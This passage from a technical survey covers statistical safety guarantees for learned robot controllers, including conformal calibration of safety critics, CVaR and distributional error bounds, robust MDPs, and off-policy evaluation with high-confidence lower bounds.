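$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta$$

For an ε of 0.001 and a β of one in a million, one failure raises the required number of runs to about 16,700, and ten failures raise it to about 34,400. In a simulation of three cars that must avoid each other, lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set from 56% to 81% of the state space. The weaker guarantee allows up to 260 unsafe states per million instead of 10.

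### Split conformal prediction

These methods are forms of *scenario optimization*, which replaces a condition on every possible case with the same condition on a random sample. Conformal prediction approaches the problem through the size of the critic's errors. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use a version called split conformal prediction, which works as follows:

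1. The program sets aside n calibration states. It runs the safety controller from each and computes the value V*(x) that the controller actually achieves.
2. It gives each state a score, s = max{0, V̂(x) − V*(x)}, which measures how far the critic overstated safety.
3. It sorts the scores and picks the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the quantile q̂.
4. For a new state, it uses V̂(x) − q̂ as the corrected value.

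The coverage statement is

$$P\big(V^*(x_{\text{new}}) \ge \hat V(x_{\text{new}}) - \hat q\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee requires the new state and the calibration states to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new state's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all the scores. With 99 calibration states and α = 0.05, q̂ is the 95th smallest calibration score, and the new score has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 of the 100 scores.

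The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 states, the coverage from a particular set has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so it could easily be 92%. With 10,000 states, the standard deviation is about 0.2 points.

In Upadhyay's UNIQ, the scores were one-step TD errors. Here the score compares the estimate with a whole run, so it also reflects errors that accumulate slowly. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimization. When the score is the negative of the run's worst margin, both methods give exactly the binomial bound above, so neither offers a stronger guarantee.

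### Calibrating a switch, then testing the whole controller

Tabbara and colleagues use the corrected value to decide when a safety controller should take over. An ordinary controller runs until its next move would lead to a state with a corrected value of zero or less. The learned safety controller then takes over until the ordinary controller's next move looks safe again.

This calibration corrects the discounted safety value, but that value can be positive on a run that later fails, so the correction doesn't guarantee a safe run. The new switching rule also changes which states the car visits. So in a second stage, Tabbara and colleagues keep the finished controller fixed, run it from fresh starting positions and count the runs that enter a failure state. The binomial bound then gives an upper limit on the probability that a new run will fail.

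They tested the method on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid an oncoming one. They trained five critics that differed only in their random initial weights, and calibrated each on 10,000 states with α = 0.06. Each state came from a different run, because states from the same run depend on one another. The table shows the results of 50 test runs per controller.

| Controller | Correction q̂ | Runs with a violation (%) |
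|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | – | 46 |
| With critic 1 | 1.61 | 8 |
| With critic 2 | 2.37 | 22 |
| With critic 3 | 0.87 | 2 |
| With critic 4 | 1.04 | 4 |
| With critic 5 | 1.16 | 6 |
| All five, choosing a critic at every step | – | 4 |
| All five, keeping one critic until the danger passes | – | 6 |

Every critic made driving safer, and the critics with larger corrections had more violations, so the size of the correction seems to be a useful measure of a critic's quality. Tabbara and colleagues say the ensemble matched its best member. The ensemble had two violations and critic 3 had one, but 50 runs are too few to tell them apart. Two violations in 50 runs show only that the violation rate is below about 12%, with 95% confidence. The ensemble's clearest benefit was that it did well despite including critic 2.

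Combining critics also weakens the calibration, because the ordinary controller keeps driving if any of the five corrected values is positive. Each correction can be too small 6% of the time, so at least one of the five could be too small up to 30% of the time. This is another case of maximization bias, and only the test of the whole controller accounts for it.

### How much of the safe set survives

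A uniform correction removes states everywhere to fix errors that may occur in only one place. Lin and Bansal showed this in 2022 with a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 meters. They deliberately stopped the critic's training early, and the correction came to 0.37 meters. Most of the errors involved one direction of travel, but the safe set shrank for every direction. They then trained a small network to predict how badly a run from each state would go, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions and corrected each group separately. This made the safe set 35% larger.

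With a fully trained critic, the correction was slightly negative, which means the critic had been too cautious. For three cars, with nine state variables in total, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set.

Sometimes no part of the learned safe set can be certified. This happened in the 2023 paper at a 99.99% requirement, for a simulated rocket that had to land without crossing no-go zones. Lin and Bansal then retrained the critic on the actual outcomes of runs, giving overestimates of safety 1,000 times the weight of underestimates. Afterward, the certified set covered 19% of the state space.

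*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) applies the same check to systems with up to 40 state variables. It compares critics trained only on the safety equation with critics that also learned from approximate solutions, which a planner found by simulating many control sequences. The table gives the size of the certified set at a 99.9% requirement, as a percentage of the state space in every row but the last, which gives it as a percentage of the true set.

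| System | State variables | Equation only | With planner's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Race car | 7 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3 | 93.7 |
| Linked system reaching a target | 40 | 38.2 | 97.1 |

The drone's true safe set covers 26.2% of its state space, so the set certified using the better critic missed very little of it. With the other critic, no states could be certified, even though the drone was the simplest system. The check can reveal that a critic is useless, but it can't produce a good certified set from a bad one.

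Sampling is still attractive because a proof that covers every state is rarely feasible. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that methods that track every reachable state work only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, while modern motion planners have millions.

### States the robot actually visits

A 99.9% certificate applies to states drawn the way the test states were, usually evenly across the state space, but a working robot visits some states more often than others. Its task may keep taking it past the same obstacle, and a filter that acts only at the last moment lets it reach the edge of the safe set, where small errors matter most. If the robot visits some states up to C times as often as they came up in the test, the unsafe share could be C times as large. With C = 20, a limit of 0.1% becomes 2%. C plays the same role as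 the concentrability coefficient in offline learning.

Repeated use adds to the risk. If each run has a 0.1% chance of failure, 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance of at least one. The certificate also covers only as much time as the simulated runs lasted, about one second in Feng and colleagues' tests. In a longer test, with runs of up to 25 seconds, their race car had no collisions in 30 runs with a safety filter and crashed every time without it. Thirty runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

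Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, try to reduce both the waste of a uniform correction and the mismatch with the states a drone meets in flight. Their program starts with a cautious certified region. When a racing drone leaves it, the program simulates 158 flights starting around the nearest point on the region's edge and shrinks the tested area until no run fails. In 500 simulated races, the full system succeeded more often than the alternatives they tried.

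The 158 runs support only a weak guarantee, which allows up to 10% of the tested area to be unsafe. Smith and colleagues also note that their limits apply to the sampled states, not to the states that occur in flight. The computation took 126 milliseconds per step on average, but the controller was supposed to act every 100 milliseconds.

### When the correction changes behavior

A stricter threshold makes the safety controller take over earlier, in states it may not have learned to handle. Tabbara and colleagues think this is why critic 2 did so badly. Its large correction often handed control to a policy trained mainly on situations closer to danger. Violations also didn't fall steadily as the threshold got stricter, though the small number of runs may explain part of that.

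People and vehicles near a robot can also react to what it does. Suppose a robot measures how pedestrians move, calculates a safe distance and starts keeping that distance. The pedestrians may then walk differently, so the measurements no longer apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency, because the policy depends on data that the policy itself changes. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety distance at which this process settles.

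Another approach is to limit how much the policy changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an allowance to the old threshold for the difference between the old and new policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy that is already safe and limits how much more likely a new policy can make any outcome. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that this controls risk only on average, so a particular deployment can still exceed the limit. It aims for a guarantee that probably holds for each deployment, but the proof is asymptotic, so the guarantee is only approximate with limited data.

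Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold while the system runs. After each step, the program checks whether the critic's one-step target fell short of its estimate by more than the current allowance. It then updates the miss rate that it uses to set the next allowance:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

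Here err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss makes the filter more cautious. In the long run, the share of misses approaches α, even if the data aren't exchangeable. With the paper's settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, and a starting value of 0.2, the share could still be as high as 23% over 600 steps.

This guarantee covers the one-step error, not the value error, and Huriot and colleagues call it soft. In a simulated driving task with camera images, the critic classified the car's state as unsafe in 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold, and in 20 to 54 with adaptive thresholds. These counts come from the critic itself, so they aren't independent evidence of safety.

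### Errors in the simulator

Running a simulator more times can't reveal a mistake in the simulator itself. If simulated brakes always work better than real ones, every clean run repeats the same error. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn the system's motion from data and compute a safe set that allows for the worst error within chosen limits. Their proof holds only if the real error stays within those limits in every state. They set the limits as a multiple of the disagreement within an ensemble, but limits set this way can be far too small, as Singh found for a four-legged robot.

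In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) tested simulated and real vehicles. They used three million simulated runs to correct a critic for three cars. In simulation, no test run that began in the corrected safe set ended in a collision. The trade-off was false alarms, since 7% to 16% of the test runs began in states that the critic marked as unsafe but stayed free of collisions.

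On three real wheeled robots, a filter with the same type of critic still allowed between 0.2 and 1.8 collisions per minute, depending on how aggressively it let the robots drive. Without a filter, there were 7.4 per minute. Some of the collisions happened after the robots had left the area covered in training, but up to 0.8 per minute happened inside it. Errors in the simulator may not have caused these, because each trial lasted 60 seconds and the critic's horizon was only one second. Kim and colleagues also tracked the robots' positions with a motion-capture system, so a robot using its own sensors would have another source of error.

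## What happens to estimates of rare, severe losses?

A certificate can guarantee that at most 0.1% of runs fail, but it doesn't limit how much damage those failures do. A cost critic includes the damage but averages it over all runs, so a rare disaster can have little effect on its estimate. To represent rare losses separately, a critic can learn the *return distribution*, which gives the probability of every possible return instead of only the average.

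### The average of the worst outcomes

Let Z be the total discounted loss from some state onward. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average of Z over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible loss. *Value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the loss at which that worst fraction begins.

Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, test their algorithm on a small grid in which a robot must get past a cliff. A long route always costs 60. A short route costs 40, but the robot has a 20% chance of falling and starting again. If each fall adds 50, the short route costs 52.5 on average, which is less than the long route, but it averages 115 in the worst 10% of runs. The algorithm chose the long route when it minimized the average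 cost of the worst 10% of runs (CVaR at the 10% level). The version that minimized the average cost of all runs had widely varying results.

Predicting average returns correctly isn't enough for choices that depend on rare, severe losses. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) describes a task in which one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. If γ = 0.5, repeating the second action gives returns spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the worst 5% average −1.9. A learned model in which both actions always give 0 predicts the average return of every policy correctly, but it also predicts that no policy can lose anything.

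### How errors in a distribution add up

The return distribution has its own Bellman equation:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

Here c is the loss on the current move, and the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. Researchers often measure errors with the *Wasserstein distance* W, the average distance outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a critic places the worst 1% of outcomes 10 too low and gets the rest right, W is 0.1.

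Adding a known loss to every outcome leaves W unchanged, and multiplying every outcome by γ multiplies W by γ. Averaging over next states can't raise W above its largest value among those states. For a fixed policy, a backup therefore multiplies the largest W by at most γ. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) restates this standard result. If each backup adds a fitting error of at most w, W is at most w/(1−γ), the same form of bound as for value errors.

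The average loss can be wrong by at most W. To find the limit for CVaR, let q(u) be the loss that a fraction u of outcomes don't exceed, and let q̂(u) be the critic's estimate of it. CVaR averages q(u) over the worst fraction α, so

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} |\hat q(u)-q(u)|\,du \le \frac{W}{\alpha}$$

The last step holds because W is the same integral taken over all outcomes, from 0 to 1. If w = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the average loss is off by at most 0.1, but CVaR at the 1% level could be off by as much as 10. At the 0.1% level the limit is 100, the full range of total losses if each step costs between 0 and 1.

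Errors this large occur only if the misplaced outcomes fall in the tail every time. Suppose a robot drives 100 steps without randomness and then has a 1% chance of a crash. Each fit makes the loss from a crash 0.1 too small, a distance of only 0.001 because crashes are 1% of outcomes. At the start, CVaR at the 1% level is 6.3 too low, while the average loss is only 0.063 too low. These errors would barely change a training loss that weights all outcomes equally.

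Several published bounds contain the same factor of 1/α. *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the error in probabilities instead of distances. In a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, CVaR can be off by up to H/α times the largest error in the cumulative probabilities. With 100 steps and α = 0.01, a probability error of a tenth of a percentage point again allows an error of 10 in CVaR.

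Storing the distribution adds error too. Yu, Xiao and Ying use a fixed set of N evenly spaced losses and, after each backup, move the probability to the nearest points. They prove that the best achievable CVaR changes by at most ε if

$$N \ge \frac{(z_{\max}-z_{\min})^2}{\alpha^2(1-\gamma)\varepsilon^2} + 1$$

where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest possible total losses. For losses between 0 and 100, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this requires about a million points for the average and 10 billion for CVaR at the 1% level. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since this is a worst-case guarantee.

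The limit on W also depends on how one measures the distance. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) averages it over the states that the policy visits instead of taking the worst state. In the simplest version, a backup shrinks this average distance by a factor of only √γ, instead of γ. With γ = 0.99, this raises the limit from 100w to about 200w.

The guarantee is weaker still when the program also chooses its actions. Suppose one action always returns 0 and another returns 10 or -10 with equal probability. Both average 0, so a tiny error can change which action the program chooses, and therefore the whole distribution of returns. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the backup for the best policy doesn't always shrink the distance between distributions, although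 the estimates still converge if that policy is unique.

### Risk of the total and risk at every step

CVaR of the whole return is a *static* risk measure. A program can instead apply CVaR at every step, which gives a *nested* measure. Yu, Haskell and Xu (2017), in *Approximate Value Iteration for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes*, study recursions of this kind:

$$J(s) = \min_a \big\{\,c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[J(s')]\,\big\}$$

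Static and nested CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose a run has 100 independent losses, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their total has a standard deviation of 10. The worst 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so static CVaR is about 21. Nested CVaR adds 2.06 at every step and comes to about 206, which is more than 20 standard deviations above the average total.

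In effect, the nested measure is calculated as if every step went as badly as the worst 5% of steps. Static CVaR measures how bad the worst 5% of whole runs are. The ratio of the nested measure to static CVaR grows with the square root of the number of steps, as does the ratio of the estimated to the true standard deviation when a program adds standard deviations instead of variances.

The nested version suits the Bellman recursion because each state needs only one number. Yu, Haskell and Xu prove that if each round adds an error of at most ε in any state, the final estimate is off by at most ε/(1−γ), plus a remainder that shrinks with more rounds. This bound contains no factor of 1/α, because errors in the estimates for the possible next states can't change their CVaR by more than the largest of those errors. But ε includes the error from estimating each one-step CVaR from samples, and that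 estimation gets harder as α shrinks.

The factor reappears in their bound for average errors. For the policy that the program learns, that bound is

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C^{1/p}\,d$$

plus sampling error. Here d is the fitting error, p sets how heavily the average weights large errors, and C measures coverage. Even with well-chosen training states, C can be 100 at the 1% level, because CVaR can give an outcome up to 100 times its real probability.

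Static CVaR has no such recursion on the original states, because the right decision can depend on what could have happened earlier. Suppose a robot loses nothing on its usual route, but the route has a 50% chance of being closed. If it is closed, the robot can take a detour with a certain loss of 10, or a shortcut with a 10% chance of losing 15.

Before the toss, the average loss in the worst 10% of all runs is 10 with the detour and 7.5 with the shortcut, so the shortcut is better. Once the route is closed, the average loss in the worst 10% of the remaining possibilities is 10 with the detour and 15 with the shortcut. A robot that recalculates at this point will abandon its plan to take the shortcut, which researchers call *time inconsistency*. To keep to the plan, it would have to switch to averaging over the worst 20% after finding the route closed.

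*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) reports that, in a broad class of risk measures that includes CVaR at every level, only the average and the worst case break down into steps of the same kind. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a proof that static CVaR can be consistent if the level changes over time, but adds that the right sequence of levels is hard to derive.

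### Carrying a loss budget

Adding one number to the state makes a recursion for static CVaR possible. Bäuerle and Ott showed this in 2011, starting from another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_t\Big\{\,t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-t,\ 0)\big]\Big\}$$

For a fixed threshold t, the remaining problem is to minimize an ordinary average, the expected loss above t. The program only has to track how much of the threshold is left. If b is left and the next loss is c, the new amount is (b − c)/γ.

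Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out two weaknesses of the 2011 version. It gives no feedback until the end of the run, which makes learning slow. A critic that outputs zero everywhere also satisfies the method's Bellman equation, so the method reaches the right answer only from restricted starting values.

Their version charges the part of each loss that exceeds the remaining budget. Without discounting, if the budget is 3 and the losses are 1, 1 and 10, the charges are 0, 0 and 9. The total is the same as before, but the feedback arrives during the run. Repeated backups now converge from any bounded starting values. The method works in four steps:

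1. It divides the possible budgets into a grid.
2. For each recorded move, it calculates the charge and the new budget for every starting budget on the grid, so one move updates all of them.
3. It learns the action with the lowest expected total charge for each state and budget.
4. For the chosen α, it searches for the starting budget that gives the lowest CVaR.

Rounding the budget introduces an error at every backup. If the grid spacing is Δ, Muni and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's CVaR is worse than the best possible by at most

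$$\frac{\gamma\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

With Δ = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, this is 9.9, almost the same as the limit of 10 for errors in the distribution. Covering budgets from −100 to 100 at this spacing would take about 200,000 grid points per state.

The method was tested on a grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. With 5,000 budget levels, the learned policies had better CVaR than the ordinary policy when α was small, and they increasingly took a longer route away from the craters. A single training run covered every α. The experiments used tables, so they don't show how well a neural network would learn values that depend on a budget.

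A robot with plenty of budget left also gains nothing by avoiding small losses, because only losses beyond the budget count. This follows from static CVaR itself, which ignores all outcomes outside the worst fraction.

Simpler approaches can fail even with perfect estimates. Muni and colleagues cite a proof that using a learned return distribution to choose the action with the best CVaR in each state optimizes neither the static nor the nested measure. They also cite work, including *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025), showing that another popular recursion doesn't recover the best policy.

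### The worst plausible model at every step

A *robust decision process* handles uncertainty about the environment by planning for the worst model in a plausible set 𝒫. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives its Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\,\big]$$

Nested CVaR is a special case, because CVaR at level α is the highest average loss that can result from changing the probabilities of outcomes without making any outcome more than 1/α times as likely. At the 5% level, static CVaR allows each whole run to become at most 20 times as likely, while nested CVaR allows a factor of up to 20 at every step.

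The best policy against this set has value v only if the worst model can be chosen separately for each state, a condition called *rectangularity*. Without it, even finding the worst model for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. But rectangularity also makes the plan more cautious, because it assumes the worst case in every state at once.

Suppose we try 100 moves from each cell of the slippery ten-cell corridor and estimate a 20% chance of slipping, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. A robust plan that allows for two standard errors assumes a 28% chance in every cell, which raises the expected journey from 11.25 moves to 12.5. If the errors in different cells are independent, two standard errors for the whole journey come to only 0.38 moves, less than a third of the 1.25 moves that the robust plan adds. In a corridor of 1,000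 cells, the robust plan adds 139 moves, while two standard errors come to only 4. The robust figure would be reasonable if the same measurement error affected every cell.

Rectangularity can also hide the benefit of learning during a task. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, where the probability of going to the first state is unknown but fixed, and the agent's actions are effectively bets on the next state. With γ = 0.99, the best policy that ignores the past has a worst-case return of −33.3, compared with −25.2 for a policy that observes one move and then bets accordingly. If 𝒫 is convex and rectangular, there is always an optimal policy that ignores the past, so the agent gains nothing from such observations.

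One way to limit the caution is to shrink the plausible set as data accumulate. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary, 2019) does this for uncertainty about the agent's own action probabilities. The method assumes that bad actions are more likely than the policy intends, and reduces this allowance as the agent visits a state more. The paper proves that the method converges to the best policy, but the version in the proof makes no allowance in states visited less than average, which are often the states where rare losses begin.

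### Losses that the data hardly contain

Improving the recursion does not make up for missing data. With 10,000 recorded runs, the estimate of CVaR at the 1% level depends on the worst 100, and a loss that occurs once in 100,000 runs will probably not appear.

Shapiro and Li show that a tiny change in the probabilities can move CVaR by any amount. If a fraction ε of outcomes is replaced by a loss of size κ, CVaR becomes at least

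$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + \varepsilon\kappa$$

A large enough κ makes this arbitrarily large, however small ε is. VaR hardly changes if ε is well below α, so statisticians call it robust. That robustness is a serious drawback for safety, because VaR at the 1% level would be the same whether the worst 0.1% of runs ended in a scratch or an explosion. Shapiro and Li note that some researchers consider CVaR's sensitivity to large losses an advantage.

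Suppose a log of 10,000 independent runs contains no losses. With 95% confidence, the chance of a crash is below about 0.03%. If a crash causes a loss of 1,000, CVaR at the 1% level could still be as high as 30. If the loss is a million, CVaR could be 30,000. The log is the same in both cases, so the size of the worst loss has to come from another source, such as an engineering analysis. Even with a known maximum loss of 1,000, showing that CVaR is below 1 would take about 300,000 runs without a loss.

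A program can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of more common ones. Suppose a crash happens only if three safeguards fail in the same run, and each fails once in 100 runs. A log of 10,000 runs contains about 100 failures of each safeguard, and if the failures are independent, the chance of a crash in any run is one in a million. But suppose a power fault also disables all three safeguards once in 10,000 runs. Crashes are then about 100 times as likely, and there is a 37% chance that the log contains no such fault.

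Extreme value theory can also be used to estimate losses beyond the data, by fitting a standard type of distribution to the largest recorded losses and extrapolating from it. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) models the tail separately from the rest of the return distribution and proves that a backup still multiplies the largest distance by at most γ. This limits how errors in the tail accumulate, but it doesn't show that the fitted distribution is right for losses larger than any in the log. For example, data from hundreds of minor bumps against furniture may be of little use for estimating the loss from a fall down a staircase.

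## Can a policy's value be checked from recorded data before it is used?

A hospital can't try an unproven treatment policy on patients just to measure its value, so researchers try to estimate that value from the records of patients whom doctors treated in the usual way. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. The records may contain few examples of the treatments the new policy would choose, and the same gaps that cause errors in a critic during training can also cause errors in this estimate.

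### Reweighting recorded runs

*Importance sampling* uses no critic and no bootstrapping. It averages the returns that actually occurred, but gives more weight to runs that are more likely under the new policy π than under the logging policy π_β:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here G_i is the return of run i, and n is the number of runs. Suppose doctors give a drug to one in five patients in a certain state, and the new policy always gives it. That decision multiplies a run's weight by 5 if the patient got the drug and by 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if the logging policy's probabilities are correct and that policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take.

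In long tasks, the weights can vary enormously. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the new policy picks the first one about 66% of the time. Each step then multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1. The average weight is always 1, so the variance of the weights is about 5.7 after 20 steps and about 13,800 after 100. Even if every return were 1, estimating the value with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 570 runs in the shorter task and 1.4 million in the longer one. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) is named after this problem.

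Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns, but makes it biased when data are scarce. If one run has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that run's return. A common warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². In the 100-step example, a million runs have an effective sample size of about 73.

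*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that in medicine, nobody knows exactly how likely a doctor was to choose each recorded action. Researchers have to estimate these probabilities, and the errors multiply too. If each estimate is 5% too low, the weight of a run with 13 decisions is almost twice what it should be.

### Bringing the critic back

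Fitted Q-evaluation trains a critic for the new policy. With a table and a task of H steps, it starts at the end and works backward:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \operatorname{average}\big[\,r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')\,\big], \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\hat Q_h(s,a)$$

The first average covers all recorded moves with action a from state s at step h. The policy's estimated value is the average of V̂ over the starting states. This method can use every relevant move, even from runs the new policy would never have completed. But its targets contain estimates, so errors again accumulate from step to step.

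For large samples, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give the variance of this estimate as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^{\beta}_h(s,a)}\right)^{2}\mathrm{Var}\big(r+V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big)\right]$$

where d_h(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s at step h under each policy. The steps' contributions add instead of multiplying. If no ratio exceeds 20, the standard error is at most about 4.5 times what the same number of runs of the new policy would give, however long the task is. This formula requires a table and a log that covers every state and action the new policy might reach. A neural critic must also be able to represent its own targets, or its errors can grow exponentially.

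*Doubly robust* estimators combine a critic with importance weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\,w_t\,\big[\,r_{t+1}+\gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

Here w_t is the product of the ratios through step t, and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. The program averages the result over the recorded runs. Since the residuals along the new policy's path add up to the value error, the second term estimates and removes that error.

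This method gives the right value on average if the weights are correct, whatever the critic, or if the critic is correct, because the brackets then average zero with any weights. When both are wrong, some bias usually remains. The method still multiplies the weights together over the steps, but it applies the product to the critic's residuals instead of whole returns. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) extended the method with a new estimator whose mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing ones.

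Liu and colleagues avoid the product by reweighting single moves instead of whole runs:

$$(1-\gamma)\,V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\beta}\left[\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\beta(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}\;r(s,a)\right]$$

V^π is the average value over the starting states, and d(s) is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s. In their example, the states form a circle. Suppose the logging policy moves clockwise 60% of the time, and the new policy moves counterclockwise 60% of the time. In the long run, both policies visit every state equally often, so the first ratio is 1. The average squared weight is about 1.2 for a single move and about 5 million for a run of 100 moves.

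The program has to learn the ratio of state distributions from the log, which must include every state that the new policy visits. The new policy's visits to a state must equal its new starts there plus discounted arrivals from other states. This balance is another recursion, but it carries visits forward instead of value backward. The program uses one function to estimate the ratios and a second to find states where the balance fails, so the second must be flexible enough to detect any imbalance. If the imbalances add up to c over all states, the estimated distribution can be off by c/(1−γ), so errors can still accumulate.

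### Lower bounds and safe policy improvement

An estimate alone doesn't show whether a policy is safe to use. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a value that the new policy exceeds with a chosen level of confidence. Their method has four steps:

1. It rescales returns to between 0 and 1, and computes the weighted return X = wG for each run.
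2. It uses a twentieth of the runs to choose a cap, c.
3. In the remaining n runs, it replaces every X above c with c. This can only lower the average.
4. It subtracts an allowance for chance from the average of the capped numbers, Y.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value is then at least

$$\bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\,S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where S² is the sample variance of Y. If the log lacks some of the new policy's actions, the bound still holds, because the missing runs count as zero, the worst possible return.

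Capping the weighted returns makes the lower bound far tighter. Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 runs of 20 steps from a simulation in which a weak car must climb a hill. The average weighted return was 0.191, and their method's 95% lower bound was 0.154. A standard bound without the cap was about −5.8 million, because a single weighted return could in principle be in the billions. The best cap was around 100. With only 1,000 runs, a cap of 100 would make the last term 0.86, so the program would have to use a much lower cap and discard more of the average.

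The second test used a simulator, based on a large company's website, in which a policy chose advertisements over 20 steps. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. It took two million runs to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and even then the lower bound on its clicks per visitor was only 0.077. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that much data within weeks, but a hospital could not.

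In *safe policy improvement*, a program replaces the old policy only if the new one passes such a test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum value and an error rate δ. The probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. The program must allow for the number of candidate policies it tests, because each extra one is another chance for an inadequate policy to pass by luck. The test covers only the average return, so a policy that passes could still make rare disasters more frequent.

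### Newer intervals

As an alternative to these cautious bounds, Wang and colleagues estimate the task's transition probabilities and rewards from the log, simulate many new logs of the same size, and apply fitted Q-evaluation to each. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. They tested this method on a small grid with a cliff, where the reward is −50 for a fall and −1 for every other move. The logging policy was partly random, and the policy being evaluated was nearly optimal. The table compares their 95% intervals with those from resampling whole recorded runs. The figures in parentheses show how often the interval contained the true value in 100 repetitions.

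| Recorded runs | Width with resampled runs | Width with simulated logs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 944 (93%) | 687 (72%) |
| 100 | 67 (99%) | 96 (86%) |
| 200 | 5.6 (94%) | 5.6 (88%) |
| 500 | 3.5 (93%) | 3.5 (95%) |
| 1,000 | 2.5 (94%) | 2.5 (94%) |

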